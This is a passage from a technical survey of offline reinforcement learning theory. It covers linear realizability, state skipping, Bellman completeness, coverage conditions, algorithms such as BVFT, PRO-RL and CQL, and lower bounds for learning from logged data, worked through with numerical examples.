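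During a skipped stretch, the episode follows the behaviour policy. That policy may be poor, but following it lowers the value only slightly because the action makes little difference in those states. Following the logged actions also avoids the reweighting of episodes that made evaluation hopeless in the 20-step coin-flip example. For $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the skipping threshold in the proof is low enough that all the skipping together lowers the value by at most 0.015.

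The proof also makes the skipping gradual. Each state has a skipping probability $\omega(s)$, which is 1 for low ranges, 0 for high ones and in between for the rest. Tkachuk and colleagues illustrate this with an episode whose next three states have skipping probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner always passes the first of these states, stops at the second with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops at the third. Suppose the logged rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the estimated values of the two possible stopping states are 4 and 3.8. The target is then

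$$0.3\,(0.2+0.5+4)+0.7\,(0.2+0.5+0.1+3.8)=4.63.$$

### Why the modified problem behaves like a linear one

In a linear Markov decision process, the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, so one-step targets are representable no matter how inaccurate the current estimates are. Linear value functions alone don't guarantee this, but Tkachuk and colleagues show that the new targets are representable once the learner skips the right states.

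Let $\tau$ be the step where the skipping stops, $f$ the value estimate used there and $\pi_0$ the behaviour policy. The average target can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_h+\dots+R_{\tau-1}+f(S_\tau)\big]=q_h^{\pi_0}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[f(S_\tau)-(R_\tau+\dots+R_H)\big].$$

The term $q_h^{\pi_0}$ is linear by assumption. The rest is a correction that arises only at states where the learner stops, which are states where the choice of action matters.

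The correction is also linear. Suppose the best action at a later state is worth 2 more than the worst. Two policies that differ only in how they act at that step can then differ in value there by any amount up to 2. We can therefore choose two policies whose values at each such state differ by exactly the correction, scaled down to fit within these limits. At any earlier state-action pair, the difference between their Q-functions equals the expected scaled correction. Both Q-functions are linear, so their difference is too. At a state where all actions are worth the same, no two such policies differ in value, so the learner has to skip it.

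The full proof is more complicated, because the later behaviour that makes one state's actions differ may not do so for another. For each step, it uses $4d\log\log d+16$ reference policies (rounded up), which is 50 for ten features. Undoing the scaling can also make the weights very large. In the example with ten steps and an error of 0.1, the limit on their size grows by a factor of about 50 million, but the required number of episodes depends on this limit only through its logarithm.

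### Why the learner needs whole episodes

The target of 4.63 used three consecutive rewards and the states between them, all from the same episode. Separate transitions can't be reassembled into episodes, so a learner that should skip the next state can't look up the rewards and states that came after it. The learner could instead estimate the skipped state's value by regression, but the purpose of skipping was to avoid relying on that estimate.

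The skipping probabilities are also multiplied along the path, so the average target depends on which states occur together in an episode. Separate transitions show only how often each state occurs. Tkachuk and colleagues conclude that separate transitions are probably insufficient even when a real policy produced them, but do not prove it.

Skipping also explains why the theorem requires a single behaviour policy. If two controllers produced the log, the average return after a state-action pair is an average of their values, weighted by how often each controller reached that pair. Each controller's value function is linear, but this average generally isn't, because the weights change from pair to pair. The learner could treat each controller's data separately, but then at least one of the two datasets would need full coverage on its own.

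### Guessing the ranges

Nobody tells the learner the ranges, and learning them seems at least as hard as the original problem. But the reference policies' weights are enough to approximate them. With ten steps and ten features, this takes 4,500 numbers: 50 vectors of ten weights for each step after the first, where the learner never skips. The 2024 algorithm considers every possible setting of these numbers. For each such guess, it does the following:

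1. It works backwards from the last step and finds all the value estimates that are consistent with the log, within statistical error, when it skips states according to the guess.
2. It discards the guess if these estimates disagree too much, on average, over the logged state-action pairs.

It selects the remaining guess with the highest estimated value at the start, and in each state takes the action with the highest estimate.

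The correct guess passes the consistency test because its targets are linear, and its estimated value is close to the best possible. A wrong guess can be selected only if it also passes the test and its estimated value is at least as high. Under full coverage, a guess with an average disagreement of $x$ on the log has an average disagreement of at most $Cx$ under any policy. The selected guess's estimated value is therefore close to what its policy will earn, even if the guess is wrong.

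Full coverage also makes it safe to choose the highest estimate, which offline learners usually have to avoid.

The search can't be done in practice, because even two candidate values for each of the 4,500 numbers would produce about $10^{1355}$ guesses. Neither the 2024 paper nor its 2025 successor gives an efficient way to find the winning guess.

### An efficient algorithm

*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, November 2026) solves this problem under essentially the same assumptions. Its algorithm works backwards through the episode without guessing, solving one convex regression per step.

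At each state, the algorithm has an estimate for every action and a bound $W$ on the error of those estimates. If the highest and lowest estimates differ by at least $2W$, it stops there and uses the highest estimate minus $W$ as the state's value. Otherwise it skips the state and follows the log.

For example, suppose the estimates for two actions are 5 and 3, and $W$ is 0.5. The algorithm uses 4.5. The first action is truly worth at least 4.5 and the second at most 3.5, so some random mixture of the two is worth exactly 4.5. If the true values are 4.8 and 3.2, the mixture takes the better action 81% of the time. The algorithm doesn't need to find this mixture, because its existence is enough to make 4.5 the exact value of a real policy. Every policy's value function is linear by assumption, so the regression for the previous step has a target that it can represent.

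If the estimates were 3.4 and 3.0, the gap would be too small to guarantee this, so the algorithm would skip the state.

### Numbers in the bounds

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds give the following numbers of episodes when each episode has ten steps, there are ten features, the concentrability is 2 and the error is 0.1 (1% of the largest possible return). The bound in the last row also needs a limit $B$ on the size of the weights, here 10.

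| Result | Leading term | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2024 | $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.6\times10^{14}$ |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 | $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $8\times10^{12}$ |
| Zheng, main theorem | $CH^7d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| Zheng, coverage of features only | $CH^3d(B^2+H^2d)/\varepsilon^2$ | $2.2\times10^{9}$ |

The 2025 improvement comes from a tighter analysis of the same algorithm. The leading term for the main theorem follows from Zheng's explicit budget, which includes every constant. With $B=10$ and a 5% chance of failure, that budget is about $2.4\times10^{21}$ episodes, ten billion times the figure in the table. The budget for the version in the last row is about $1.8\times10^{16}$. The main theorem's budget is smaller only when $B$ is in the thousands, because it grows with the logarithm of $B$, while the last row's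 grows with the square of $B$.

The 2024 formula gives much larger numbers of episodes for longer tasks. A D4RL locomotion episode can last 1,000 steps. At that length, with the permitted error still at 1% of the largest return, the formula gives $1.6\times10^{24}$ episodes, while a log of a million steps contains about a thousand such episodes.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and a particular problem may need far less data. In the three-step version of the hidden-set example, the 2024 formula gives about $9\times10^{8}$ episodes for an error of 0.1, but about 100 are enough to choose the right action most of the time. Nobody has shown that the large powers of $H$ and $d$ are necessary. Zheng's lower bound shows only that halving the error can require four times as much data. For an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 19 episodes.

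The theorems allow only slight inaccuracy in the features. With the same numbers, and ignoring constants, the 2024 theorem allows the linear formula to be off by about $2.5\times10^{-10}$ on values of up to 10. Zheng's features-only version allows about $3.5\times10^{-5}$. Above that, its guarantee weakens by up to 2,200 times the inaccuracy, so an inaccuracy of 0.001 could weaken it by 2.2 on values of up to 10.

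### Why one representable policy is not enough

Jia and colleagues proved that evaluating a policy can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with complete trajectories and full coverage. This doesn't contradict the positive results, because the theorem by Jia and colleagues assumes only that the value function of the policy under evaluation is representable, while the positive results assume this for every policy.

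The positive proofs rely heavily on this extra assumption. In the 2024 proof, the correction is a difference between the values of two specially constructed policies, and Zheng's targets are the values of a mixture that nobody intends to run. If only one policy's value function is representable, regression may be unable to fit any of these quantities.

The 2024 theorem was also about finding a good policy, while the one by Jia and colleagues was about evaluating a given one. In 2025, Tkachuk and colleagues removed that difference by showing that about $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to evaluate any given policy, provided the learner knows the behaviour policy. With the numbers above, this is $3.2\times10^{13}$ episodes.

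A guess replaces the actions of the policy under evaluation with the behaviour policy's actions in the skipped states. The evaluation algorithm selects the guess for which this replacement changes the estimated values least. It needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities to calculate the change. It can't select the guess with the highest value, because the policy under evaluation may be a bad one.

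The 2025 paper's summary table also lists nonlinear function classes as impossible with trajectory data, citing Foster and colleagues. This entry is doubtful because Foster and colleagues' proof uses separate transitions. The proof's two candidate functions can serve as the features of a linear class, so the same construction would contradict the 2024 theorem if it worked with complete trajectories. Their result therefore leaves open whether trajectories are enough for nonlinear classes such as neural networks.

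### Two benefits of complete trajectories

Che gives two reasons why complete trajectories help: they exclude unreachable states and let the learner add up rewards over several steps. The hidden-set example shows that exclusion can be enough by itself. If somebody split the 100 coin-flip episodes into separate transitions and shuffled them, every intermediate record would still come from a planted state, and the learner could still identify the family from the frequency of X. Tkachuk and colleagues left open whether exclusion is enough for every problem with linear value functions.

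Multi-step returns, by contrast, appear to be enough under the theorem's assumptions, even if records from unreachable states stay in the data. Suppose the cleaning robot's log also contained episodes that started on the shelf and continued to the end under the same behaviour policy. In Zheng's proof, the average regression target equals a real policy's value at every state-action pair, including pairs that no policy reaches. The linearity assumption also covers those pairs, so the same weights fit both the shelf and floor records. The shelf records would take up part of the log and raise $C$, but would not bias the estimates.

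This conclusion depends on the features being right in unreachable states, which is hard to check. In the A-B-U example they were wrong, because B and U shared one value. Multi-step returns still help there because B offers only one action, so the learner skips B and correctly values "go" at 0.9 without using the shared value. If B offered a choice that mattered, the learner would have to stop there and use the estimates at B, which the U records could distort. Excluding unreachable states is therefore most useful when the features describe reachable states well but unreachable ones badly.

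### Lambda-returns

Practitioners already have a simple way to use several steps of an episode. An $n$-step return $G_{t:t+n}$ adds up $n$ logged rewards and then the estimated value of the state reached. A lambda-return is a weighted average of these over all lengths, in which each extra step multiplies the weight by $\lambda$. With $N$ steps left, it is

$$G_t^{\lambda}=\frac{G_{t:t+1}+\lambda\,G_{t:t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{N-1}\,G_{t:t+N}}{1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{N-1}}.$$

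At $\lambda=0$ this is the ordinary one-step target, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1, the weights on all return lengths become equal. With three steps left and $\lambda=0.5$, the one-, two- and three-step returns get weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. Che recommends lambda-returns as a practical substitute for the 2024 algorithm because they rely less on any single bootstrapping target.

A fixed $\lambda$ weights returns the same way whether or not the choice of action matters in a state. Suppose the robot's next state is a fork where one action is worth 10 and the other 0, and the behaviour policy chose between them by coin flip. The one-step target is 10, which is correct for a robot that will choose well. The two-step return averages 5 because half the logged episodes took the wrong turn. With two steps left and $\lambda=0.5$, the lambda-return averages 8.3. If the robot could get 9 by going elsewhere,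 it would wrongly avoid the fork.

Che therefore left open how to set $\lambda$ separately for each state. Tkachuk and colleagues point out that the skipping target is already a lambda-return with a state-dependent $\lambda$, equal to the skipping probability. At the fork, $\lambda$ would be 0 and the target 10. Their algorithm has to search for these probabilities, but Zheng's rule can be calculated directly. It sets $\lambda$ to 1 where the estimates differ by less than $2W$, and to 0 elsewhere. The guarantee applies to linear estimates, so a neural network would need another reliable error bound in place of $W$.

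### Would partial coverage be enough?

All these theorems about representable value functions assume that the log covers every policy, which few real logs do. Che suspects that a log that covers one policy would be enough to match that policy, if the log contains complete trajectories and every policy's value function is representable, and expects the same multi-step returns to work in that case.

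With partial coverage, a learner has to be pessimistic, so it subtracts a penalty from its value estimates. That penalty can make a target unrepresentable, even under Bellman completeness. But once the learner skips the right states, its targets are linear for any bounded estimate at the stopping state, including one with a penalty subtracted.

Finding the right states to skip is harder. A wrong guess in the 2024 algorithm might pass the consistency test on the logged pairs but greatly overestimate an action missing from the log. Selecting the highest value would then favour that guess. Zheng's algorithm is already pessimistic, but its $W$ is the largest error bound over all actions in a state, including actions the covered policy never takes. The proof also needs $W$ to be small on average along the path of the learned policy, which may leave the covered region.

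None of the 2026 results discussed here settles the conjecture. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves a lower bound that extends to trajectory data, but it assumes Bellman completeness and a representable $Q^{\star}$ instead of representable value functions for every policy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a positive result that requires coverage of only the best policy, even with a single reward label per episode, but it also assumes Bellman completeness.

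Zheng's features-only version weakens the coverage condition in a different way. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_h^{\pi}}\big[\phi\phi^{\top}\big]\preceq C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}\big[\phi\phi^{\top}\big]$$

for every policy $\pi$, which means that the log must vary enough in every direction of feature space that a policy can explore. The log can omit a state altogether if other states have suitable features. With separate transitions, coverage of this kind is not enough: Che cites a theorem that learning can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples even when the log covers every direction of feature space. For ten features and 100 steps, that is about $10^{70}$. With complete trajectories, Zheng's leading term for the same case is about $10^{15}$, taking $B=100$, an error of 0.1 and the most even coverage possible. But the condition still applies to every policy, so it does not answer Che's question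 about covering only one.

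## Which assumptions and algorithms help when the data cannot be collected again?

A hospital can't treat last year's patients again to get better records. If it has only a log of separate transitions, some of which may be unreachable, it has to assume more about the function class, the coverage or the environment, and choose an algorithm that uses that assumption. Any assumption that comes with a guarantee must rule out the hidden-set example by Foster and colleagues, in which no learner could tell the reachable "planted" states from the unreachable ones. All the guarantees below also assume that the records are true.

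### Bellman completeness

Under Bellman completeness, the function class can represent fitted Q-iteration's average target at every state-action pair, reachable or not. The regression can therefore fit both the cleaning robot's shelf records and its floor records without a trade-off. In the A-B-U example, the class that gives B and U the same value isn't complete, which is why the regression produced the compromise value of 1.9.

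Under completeness, unreachable records do almost no harm. If adding shelf records doubles the length of a log, it also doubles $C$ and therefore the number of records that fitted Q-iteration needs, so the guarantee is as good as before.

This guarantee does not cover the hidden-set example because the example's two candidate functions do not form a complete class. Foster and colleagues show this by backing up $f_1$, the correct function for family 1, in an environment from family 2. Without the common discount factor, $f_1$ assigns values of 1 to X, 0 to Y and 1/3 to Z. Planted and unplanted states both lead to Y half the time. Otherwise, a planted state leads to X, so its backup is 1/2, and an unplanted state leads to Z, so its backup is 1/6.

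The backup therefore takes different values at planted and unplanted states, so every hidden set produces a different backup, and a complete class must contain all of them. With 1,000 intermediate states, family 2 alone has about $5\times10^{242}$ hidden sets. Fitted Q-iteration still works, but the number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of the class size, and here that logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of states.

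In practice, nobody can confirm completeness from a log, because it depends on the average over next states and the log usually shows only one next state for each state and action. Xie and Jiang mention one case where completeness provably holds, the linear Markov decision process, but the learner has to know the right features in advance.

### Covering everything that can happen next

The second option leaves the function class alone and asks more of the data. Xie and Jiang assume only that the class contains $Q^{\star}$, but they require

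$$\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}\le C_S,\qquad \frac{d_0(s)}{\mu(s)}\le C_S,\qquad \mu(a\mid s)\ge\frac{1}{C_A}$$

for all states and actions, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of the log that starts in $s$. This is pushforward coverage, and its coefficient is $C=C_SC_A$. Ordinary concentrability considers only states that a policy can reach. Pushforward coverage considers whatever can follow any state at all, so if the robot could fall from the shelf onto a cupboard, the log must also show what happens on the cupboard.

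The hidden-set log fails this test at Z. Unplanted states often lead to Z, but no record starts at Z, so the ratio is infinite. If we give Z one-ninth of the log and shrink everything else in proportion, every ratio is finite, with $C=18$, and the log includes Z's reward, which identifies the family.

Xie and Jiang's algorithm, BVFT (Batch Value-Function Tournament), compares the candidate functions in pairs. To test a candidate $f$ against a candidate $f'$, it does the following:

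1. It rounds the values of both functions to a grid.
2. It puts two state-action pairs in the same group if $f$ gives them the same rounded value and $f'$ does too.
3. It computes bootstrapping targets from $f$ and averages them within each group.
4. It scores $f$ by how far its values are from these averages across the log.

Each candidate keeps its worst score, and the candidate with the lowest worst score wins.

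Averaging within groups creates a simplified environment in which all members of a group behave alike. Like any environment, it has exactly one function that its backup leaves unchanged. If $Q^{\star}$ is one of the two candidates, all members of a group have nearly the same true value, so the unchanged function is $Q^{\star}$, up to rounding. A bad candidate therefore gets a bad score when compared with $Q^{\star}$. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may produce meaningless scores, but these can't offset the bad score a candidate gets against $Q^{\star}$.

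Suppose the data in the extended log came from family 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The wrong function, $f_2$, gives Z a value of 10, but its target is 1/3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.33. The right function gives Z a value of 3.33, which equals its target. On the original log, both functions would match their targets, apart from sampling error.

The algorithm handles the functions two at a time to keep the number of groups manageable. If each function can take 20 rounded values, two functions create at most 400 groups, while ten functions together could create $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

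Merging states also makes the strict coverage condition necessary. Action 2 never leads to Z in the real environment, but in the simplified one it leads to a merged intermediate state that goes to Z with probability 3/8. Estimation errors propagate through the simplified environment, so the log has to cover the states reachable there. Pushforward coverage guarantees this for every grouping, because merging only averages transition probabilities that already meet the limit.

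BVFT needs a number of records on the order of

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible return. Halving the loss takes 16 times as much data, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the last factor alone is 100 million. The algorithm also has to compare every pair of functions, which is hopeless for a neural network's full class. Xie and Jiang suggest a more practical use, choosing among Q-functions that other methods have already trained. Twenty finished functions require only 380 comparisons, and the class meets the realizability condition if one of the twenty is close to correct.

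Removing unreachable data can worsen coverage by this measure. Xie and Jiang consider environments where every transition distribution is a mixture of $d$ basic distributions. A log spread evenly over those $d$ distributions and all actions has $C\le d|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. But if no policy can reach one of the basic distributions, data collected by running policies may never have a small $C$.

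Pushforward coverage isn't always necessary for BVFT. Xie and Jiang found a simple on-policy case in which BVFT works without it. They also found a case with policy-collected data in which their proof fails, and they left the exact condition open.

### Deterministic dynamics

When transitions are deterministic, the variance term that misled the learner in the hidden-set example disappears. Choosing the candidate with the smallest squared error is then safe under the usual concentrability and realizability assumptions.

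The hidden-set example can't exist in a deterministic environment, where each intermediate state always leads to the same end state. An intermediate state that leads to X would be worth more than one that leads to Y, so $Q^{\star}$ would depend on where each one leads. A function class containing the correct $Q^{\star}$ for every possible arrangement would again be exponentially large.

Slight randomness in the transitions has a limited effect on the ranking of candidates. Suppose the next state's value varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 under every candidate. The variance term then adds at most 0.01 to a candidate's squared error, so it can reverse the ranking of two candidates only if their true squared errors are within 0.01 of each other. A cleaning robot on a hard floor might meet this condition, but hospital patients vary far more in their response to the same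 treatment.

### Giving unreachable records zero weight

A learner could also estimate how relevant each record is. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, use a second function class $\mathcal{W}$ for the occupancy ratio

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

which compares how often a good policy visits a pair with how often the pair occurs in the log. For a shelf record, the correct ratio is zero.

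Their method starts from a way of writing reinforcement learning as a linear program. Instead of searching for a policy, it searches for the occupancy $d$ with the highest average reward, subject to one equation for each state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

A state can have nonzero occupancy only if episodes start there or transitions lead there from other states. Neither is true of the shelf, so its occupancy is zero. This holds even if a robot on the shelf would stay there forever, because $d=\gamma d$ has only the solution zero.

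A learner can't check an equation for every state, so it gives each state a multiplier $v(s)$, which acts as a price for violating that state's equation. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, PRO-RL, chooses $w$ to maximize the following score after an opponent has chosen $v$ to minimize it:

$$L(v,w)=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[v(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s))\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\psi(w(s,a))].$$

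The last term uses a strongly convex function $\psi$ to penalize policies that visit states and actions in very different proportions from those in the log. When that penalty is zero, the best $v$ is the optimal value function.

In the A-B-U example, the policy that chooses "go" has an occupancy of 0.1 at A, 0.09 at B and zero at U. Without the penalty, its score is 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The safe action has a higher score, 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the U records don't affect either score.

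The value class still has to be accurate at U. Suppose $\mathcal{W}$ also contains a wrong candidate that moves the occupancy of 0.09 from B to U, for a reward of 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. If every function in the value class gives B and U the same value, the opponent can't penalize the move, and the algorithm chooses "go". If the class contains the true values, 1 at B and 10 at U, the opponent can use them to reduce the score to 0.09. The second function class is therefore an additional requirement and doesn't make up for errors in the first.

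The hidden-set example does not meet the additional requirement. The correct ratio is positive at planted states and zero at unplanted ones, so $\mathcal{W}$ must contain a different function for each hidden set. The number of records that PRO-RL needs grows with the logarithm of the size of $\mathcal{W}$, and therefore with the number of states.

PRO-RL's main guarantee doesn't require the log to come from a policy, and the log has to cover only the best policy and the policy that is best after the penalty. If the learner doesn't know the behaviour policy, it can estimate it by imitation. To simplify the proof, Zhan and colleagues assume every state has some probability of being a starting state. This probability can be arbitrarily small without affecting the bounds, so the correct weight of a shelf record is negligible rather than exactly zero.

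This requires a large amount of data. The number of records needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized policy grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. For the best policy without a penalty, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many records.

Zhan and colleagues use an example to show why they need the penalty. An agent can go left to a state that gives a reward of 1, or right to a state where one of two actions gives a reward of 1. The log has no records from the state on the right, so an agent that goes there has to guess. Both directions still have an optimal value of 1, and without the penalty the algorithm may choose either, even with unlimited data. The penalty rules out going right because the log doesn't cover the state that follows.

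### Pessimism based on counts

A count-based penalty applies to rare state-action pairs, so it has little effect on a thoroughly logged shelf. In the hidden-set log, each unreachable intermediate pair appears exactly as often as a planted pair, so the penalty can't distinguish them.

Counting can also make an algorithm overconfident. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so the algorithm has to count similar states together. If it can't distinguish one floor record from 99 shelf records, it counts 100 records for the floor state, and a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is only a tenth of what it would be for the floor record alone.

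Pessimism is better suited to missing records. In the hidden-set example, a pessimistic learner that merges the intermediate states could give Z the lowest possible value, zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, it would estimate action 2 at 8.1 × 1/8 = 1.01, where 8.1 is $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ and 1/8 is the frequency of X. It would therefore always choose action 1, which is worth 3.04. This is correct in family 1, but in family 2 it gives up a return of 4.05. Pessimism guarantees a return of 3.04 here, but it doesn't make the learner near-optimal in both families.

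### Conservative Q-learning and ensemble minima

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a widely used algorithm that penalizes actions instead of counting records. In the form that Liu, Snyder and Wei analyse in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(s)-f(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(f(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{T}}f(s,a))^2\big].$$

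Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log, $f(s)$ is the highest value that $f$ gives to any action in state $s$ (CQL uses a slightly softened maximum), and $\hat{\mathcal{T}}f$ is the regression estimate of the backup. If the logged action has a value of 3 and an action missing from the log has an extrapolated value of 5, the first term is 2, and CQL pushes the 5 down, which directly addresses the missing-action problem.

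CQL does little about unreachable states. In the A-B-U example, B and U each have only one action, so the first term is zero in both. At A, suppose the log contains both actions equally often and the U records have raised the estimate for "go" to 1.71. The first term is then half the gap between 1.71 and the safe action's 1.5. CQL can close this gap, but the term is zero once the two estimates are equal, so it won't push the safe action's estimate above that of "go".

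Liu, Snyder and Wei prove the first guarantee for CQL with general function classes. The guarantee requires admissible data, which rules out unreachable transitions. The proof uses this condition to show that CQL's penalty lowers the estimated value at the start of the episode. When the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, the penalty equals the sum of the drops in average value from each step to the next, plus a constant. If each step's logged states are the ones the previous step leads to, all the values in this sum cancel except the one at the start. Shelf records that appear at a later step without a transition leading to them would not cancel, so the penalty would partly lower the shelf's value instead.

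The guarantee also requires $Q^{\star}$ in the function class, Bellman completeness, coverage of the best policy, and a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for deviating from a reference policy. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the error bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. The bound is also proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, so making the penalty ten times weaker makes the bound 100 times larger.

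Ensemble minima such as RAVL's can't reveal the spurious records in the A-B-U example, because every member fits them. In the hidden-set example, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both fit the log perfectly, so an ensemble might contain both. The minimum would then be 2.03 for action 2 and 3.04 for action 1, and the learner would choose action 1 in both families, like the pessimistic learner above. If every member happened to learn $f_2$, the members would agree and the learner would have no warning.

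### Completeness is not enough under partial coverage

Fitted Q-iteration needs full coverage, which few logs provide. Researchers asked whether Bellman completeness and a representable $Q^{\star}$ would be enough if the log covered only the best policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei proved that these conditions are not enough, using an example in which a real policy collected every record. That example's log contains no spurious transitions, so cleaning it wouldn't help.

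An episode has three steps. At the start, the agent chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability $1/2+\Delta$. The lower-paying action leads to a random state in a risky group, and the higher-paying action leads to a random state in a safe group. The two groups are equally large, and nothing about a state shows which group it belongs to. At the second step, the agent has no choice. States in the risky group lead to one final state and those in the safe group to another, where the agent chooses between $x$, $y$ and $z$:

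| Last action | Reward after the risky group | Reward after the safe group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 |
| The better of $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 0 |
| The worse of $x$ and $y$ | −2 | −2 |

The four families of environments come from two unknowns: whether $u$ or $v$ leads to the risky group, and whether $x$ or $y$ is the worse action. Within a family, the environments differ in how they divide the middle states into groups.

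The behaviour policy chooses $u$ and $v$ equally often and always ends with $z$. The best policy takes the first action with the higher reward and then $z$, so the log covers that policy well. The log has no record of what $x$ or $y$ does.

With $\Delta=0.01$, the best policy earns 0.51 + 1 = 1.51 on average. An agent that picks the wrong first action and then plays $z$ earns 0.5. If it guesses between $x$ and $y$ instead, it earns 0.5 + (1 − 2)/2 = 0. The first rewards differ by only 0.01, but confusing them lowers the average return by at least 1.01.

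Bellman completeness holds with only four functions. The best last action gives a reward of 1 after either group, so the backup gives every middle state a value of 1. One step earlier, the two first actions are worth 1.5 and 1.51, in one order or the other. Two possible orders and two possible sets of final values make four functions. In the hidden-set example, a complete class had to be huge because the backups depended on which states were planted. Here the backups are the same for both groups because the maximum includes an action that never appears in the log.

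The learner has two ways to find the right first action. It can compare the first rewards, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records, or 10,000 for $\Delta=0.01$. It can also look for a middle state that appears both after a first action and at the beginning of another record, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{S}$ records when there are $S$ states. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

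$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\Big\{\sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

records to keep the average loss below $\varepsilon$. Their intermediate bounds also give concrete numbers. With $\Delta=0.001$, a trillion states in each group and 1,000 records from each step, every algorithm loses at least 0.43 on average.

With complete episodes, the learner can solve this version immediately by following $u$ to the end. To prevent this, Liu, Snyder and Wei adapt an idea from Jia and colleagues and repeat the middle layer many times. In most of these layers, the agent can stay in its group without penalty or move to a random state from either group with a penalty of 2. The best policy always stays, while the behaviour policy chooses between the two with equal probability. A single move to a random state erases the effect of the first action. In an episode of 24 steps, the chance that the behaviour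 policy never makes such a move is about one in a million.

With complete trajectories, the lower bound is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is a polynomial in $H$. The theorem by Tkachuk and colleagues is compatible with this, because it assumes full coverage and linear value functions for every policy.

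Liu, Snyder and Wei also list two earlier positive results for partial coverage with completeness. One requires the function class to represent the value functions of all policies instead of only the best policy's, and the other requires the class to be linear. The new impossibility result therefore applies to general classes that represent only $Q^{\star}$.

### Estimating values and choosing a policy

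In the four-family example, the learner can know the value of every logged pair to within 0.01 and still make a mistake that costs 1.01. Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore divide the problem in two. The learner first uses the log to eliminate candidate value functions, which leaves a set $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{conf}}$ of plausible ones. It then has to choose a policy that does well whichever of them is true. For any $\eta>0$, their algorithm guarantees

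$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \mathrm{Dec}_{\eta}(\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{conf}})+\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{conf}}}D^{\pi^{\star}}(f\,\|\,M^{\star}).$$

The second term is the estimation error. $D^{\pi^{\star}}(f\,\|\,M^{\star})$ measures how badly $f$ violates the true environment's Bellman equation along the path of the best policy. The first term is the decision complexity:

$$\mathrm{Dec}_{\eta}=\min_{\rho}\max_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\Big[J_M(\pi_M)-J_M(\pi)-\eta\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{conf}}}D^{\pi_M}(f\,\|\,M)\Big].$$

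This describes a game in which the learner chooses a random mixture $\rho$ of policies and an opponent chooses the environment $M$. The opponent is limited to environments whose optimal value function is still plausible, and it looks for the one where the mixture falls furthest short of $M$'s best policy $\pi_M$. The subtracted term penalizes the opponent for choosing an environment that fits badly with the remaining candidates. If the log covers the best policy, the true environment fits well, because the data would have eliminated candidates that violate its Bellman equation.

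A choice among three actions shows why the game matters. Under one plausible function, $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0. Under the other, the values are reversed. The third action, $z$, is worth 0.99 under both. Many pessimistic methods select the function with the lowest optimal value and follow its best action. Both functions have an optimal value of 1, so these methods choose $x$ or $y$ and may lose 1. A learner that considers the worst case for each policy chooses $z$ and loses 0.01.

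Any of three conditions keeps the decision complexity under control:

- **A value gap.** In every state, the best action is better than the next best by at least $\Delta$. The bound on the loss is proportional to $1/\Delta$, so a gap ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data.
- **A curved decision boundary.** This condition suits continuous actions, where there is always another action almost as good as the best. Actions with similar features must have similar consequences under every policy, and values must fall at a minimum rate as the features move away from those of the best action.
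- **Regularization.** The objective includes a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. If that policy always plays $z$ in the four-family example, then $x$ and $y$ are no longer acceptable, and the risky group is worth 0 instead of 1. The function class then has to distinguish the two groups, so four functions are no longer enough.

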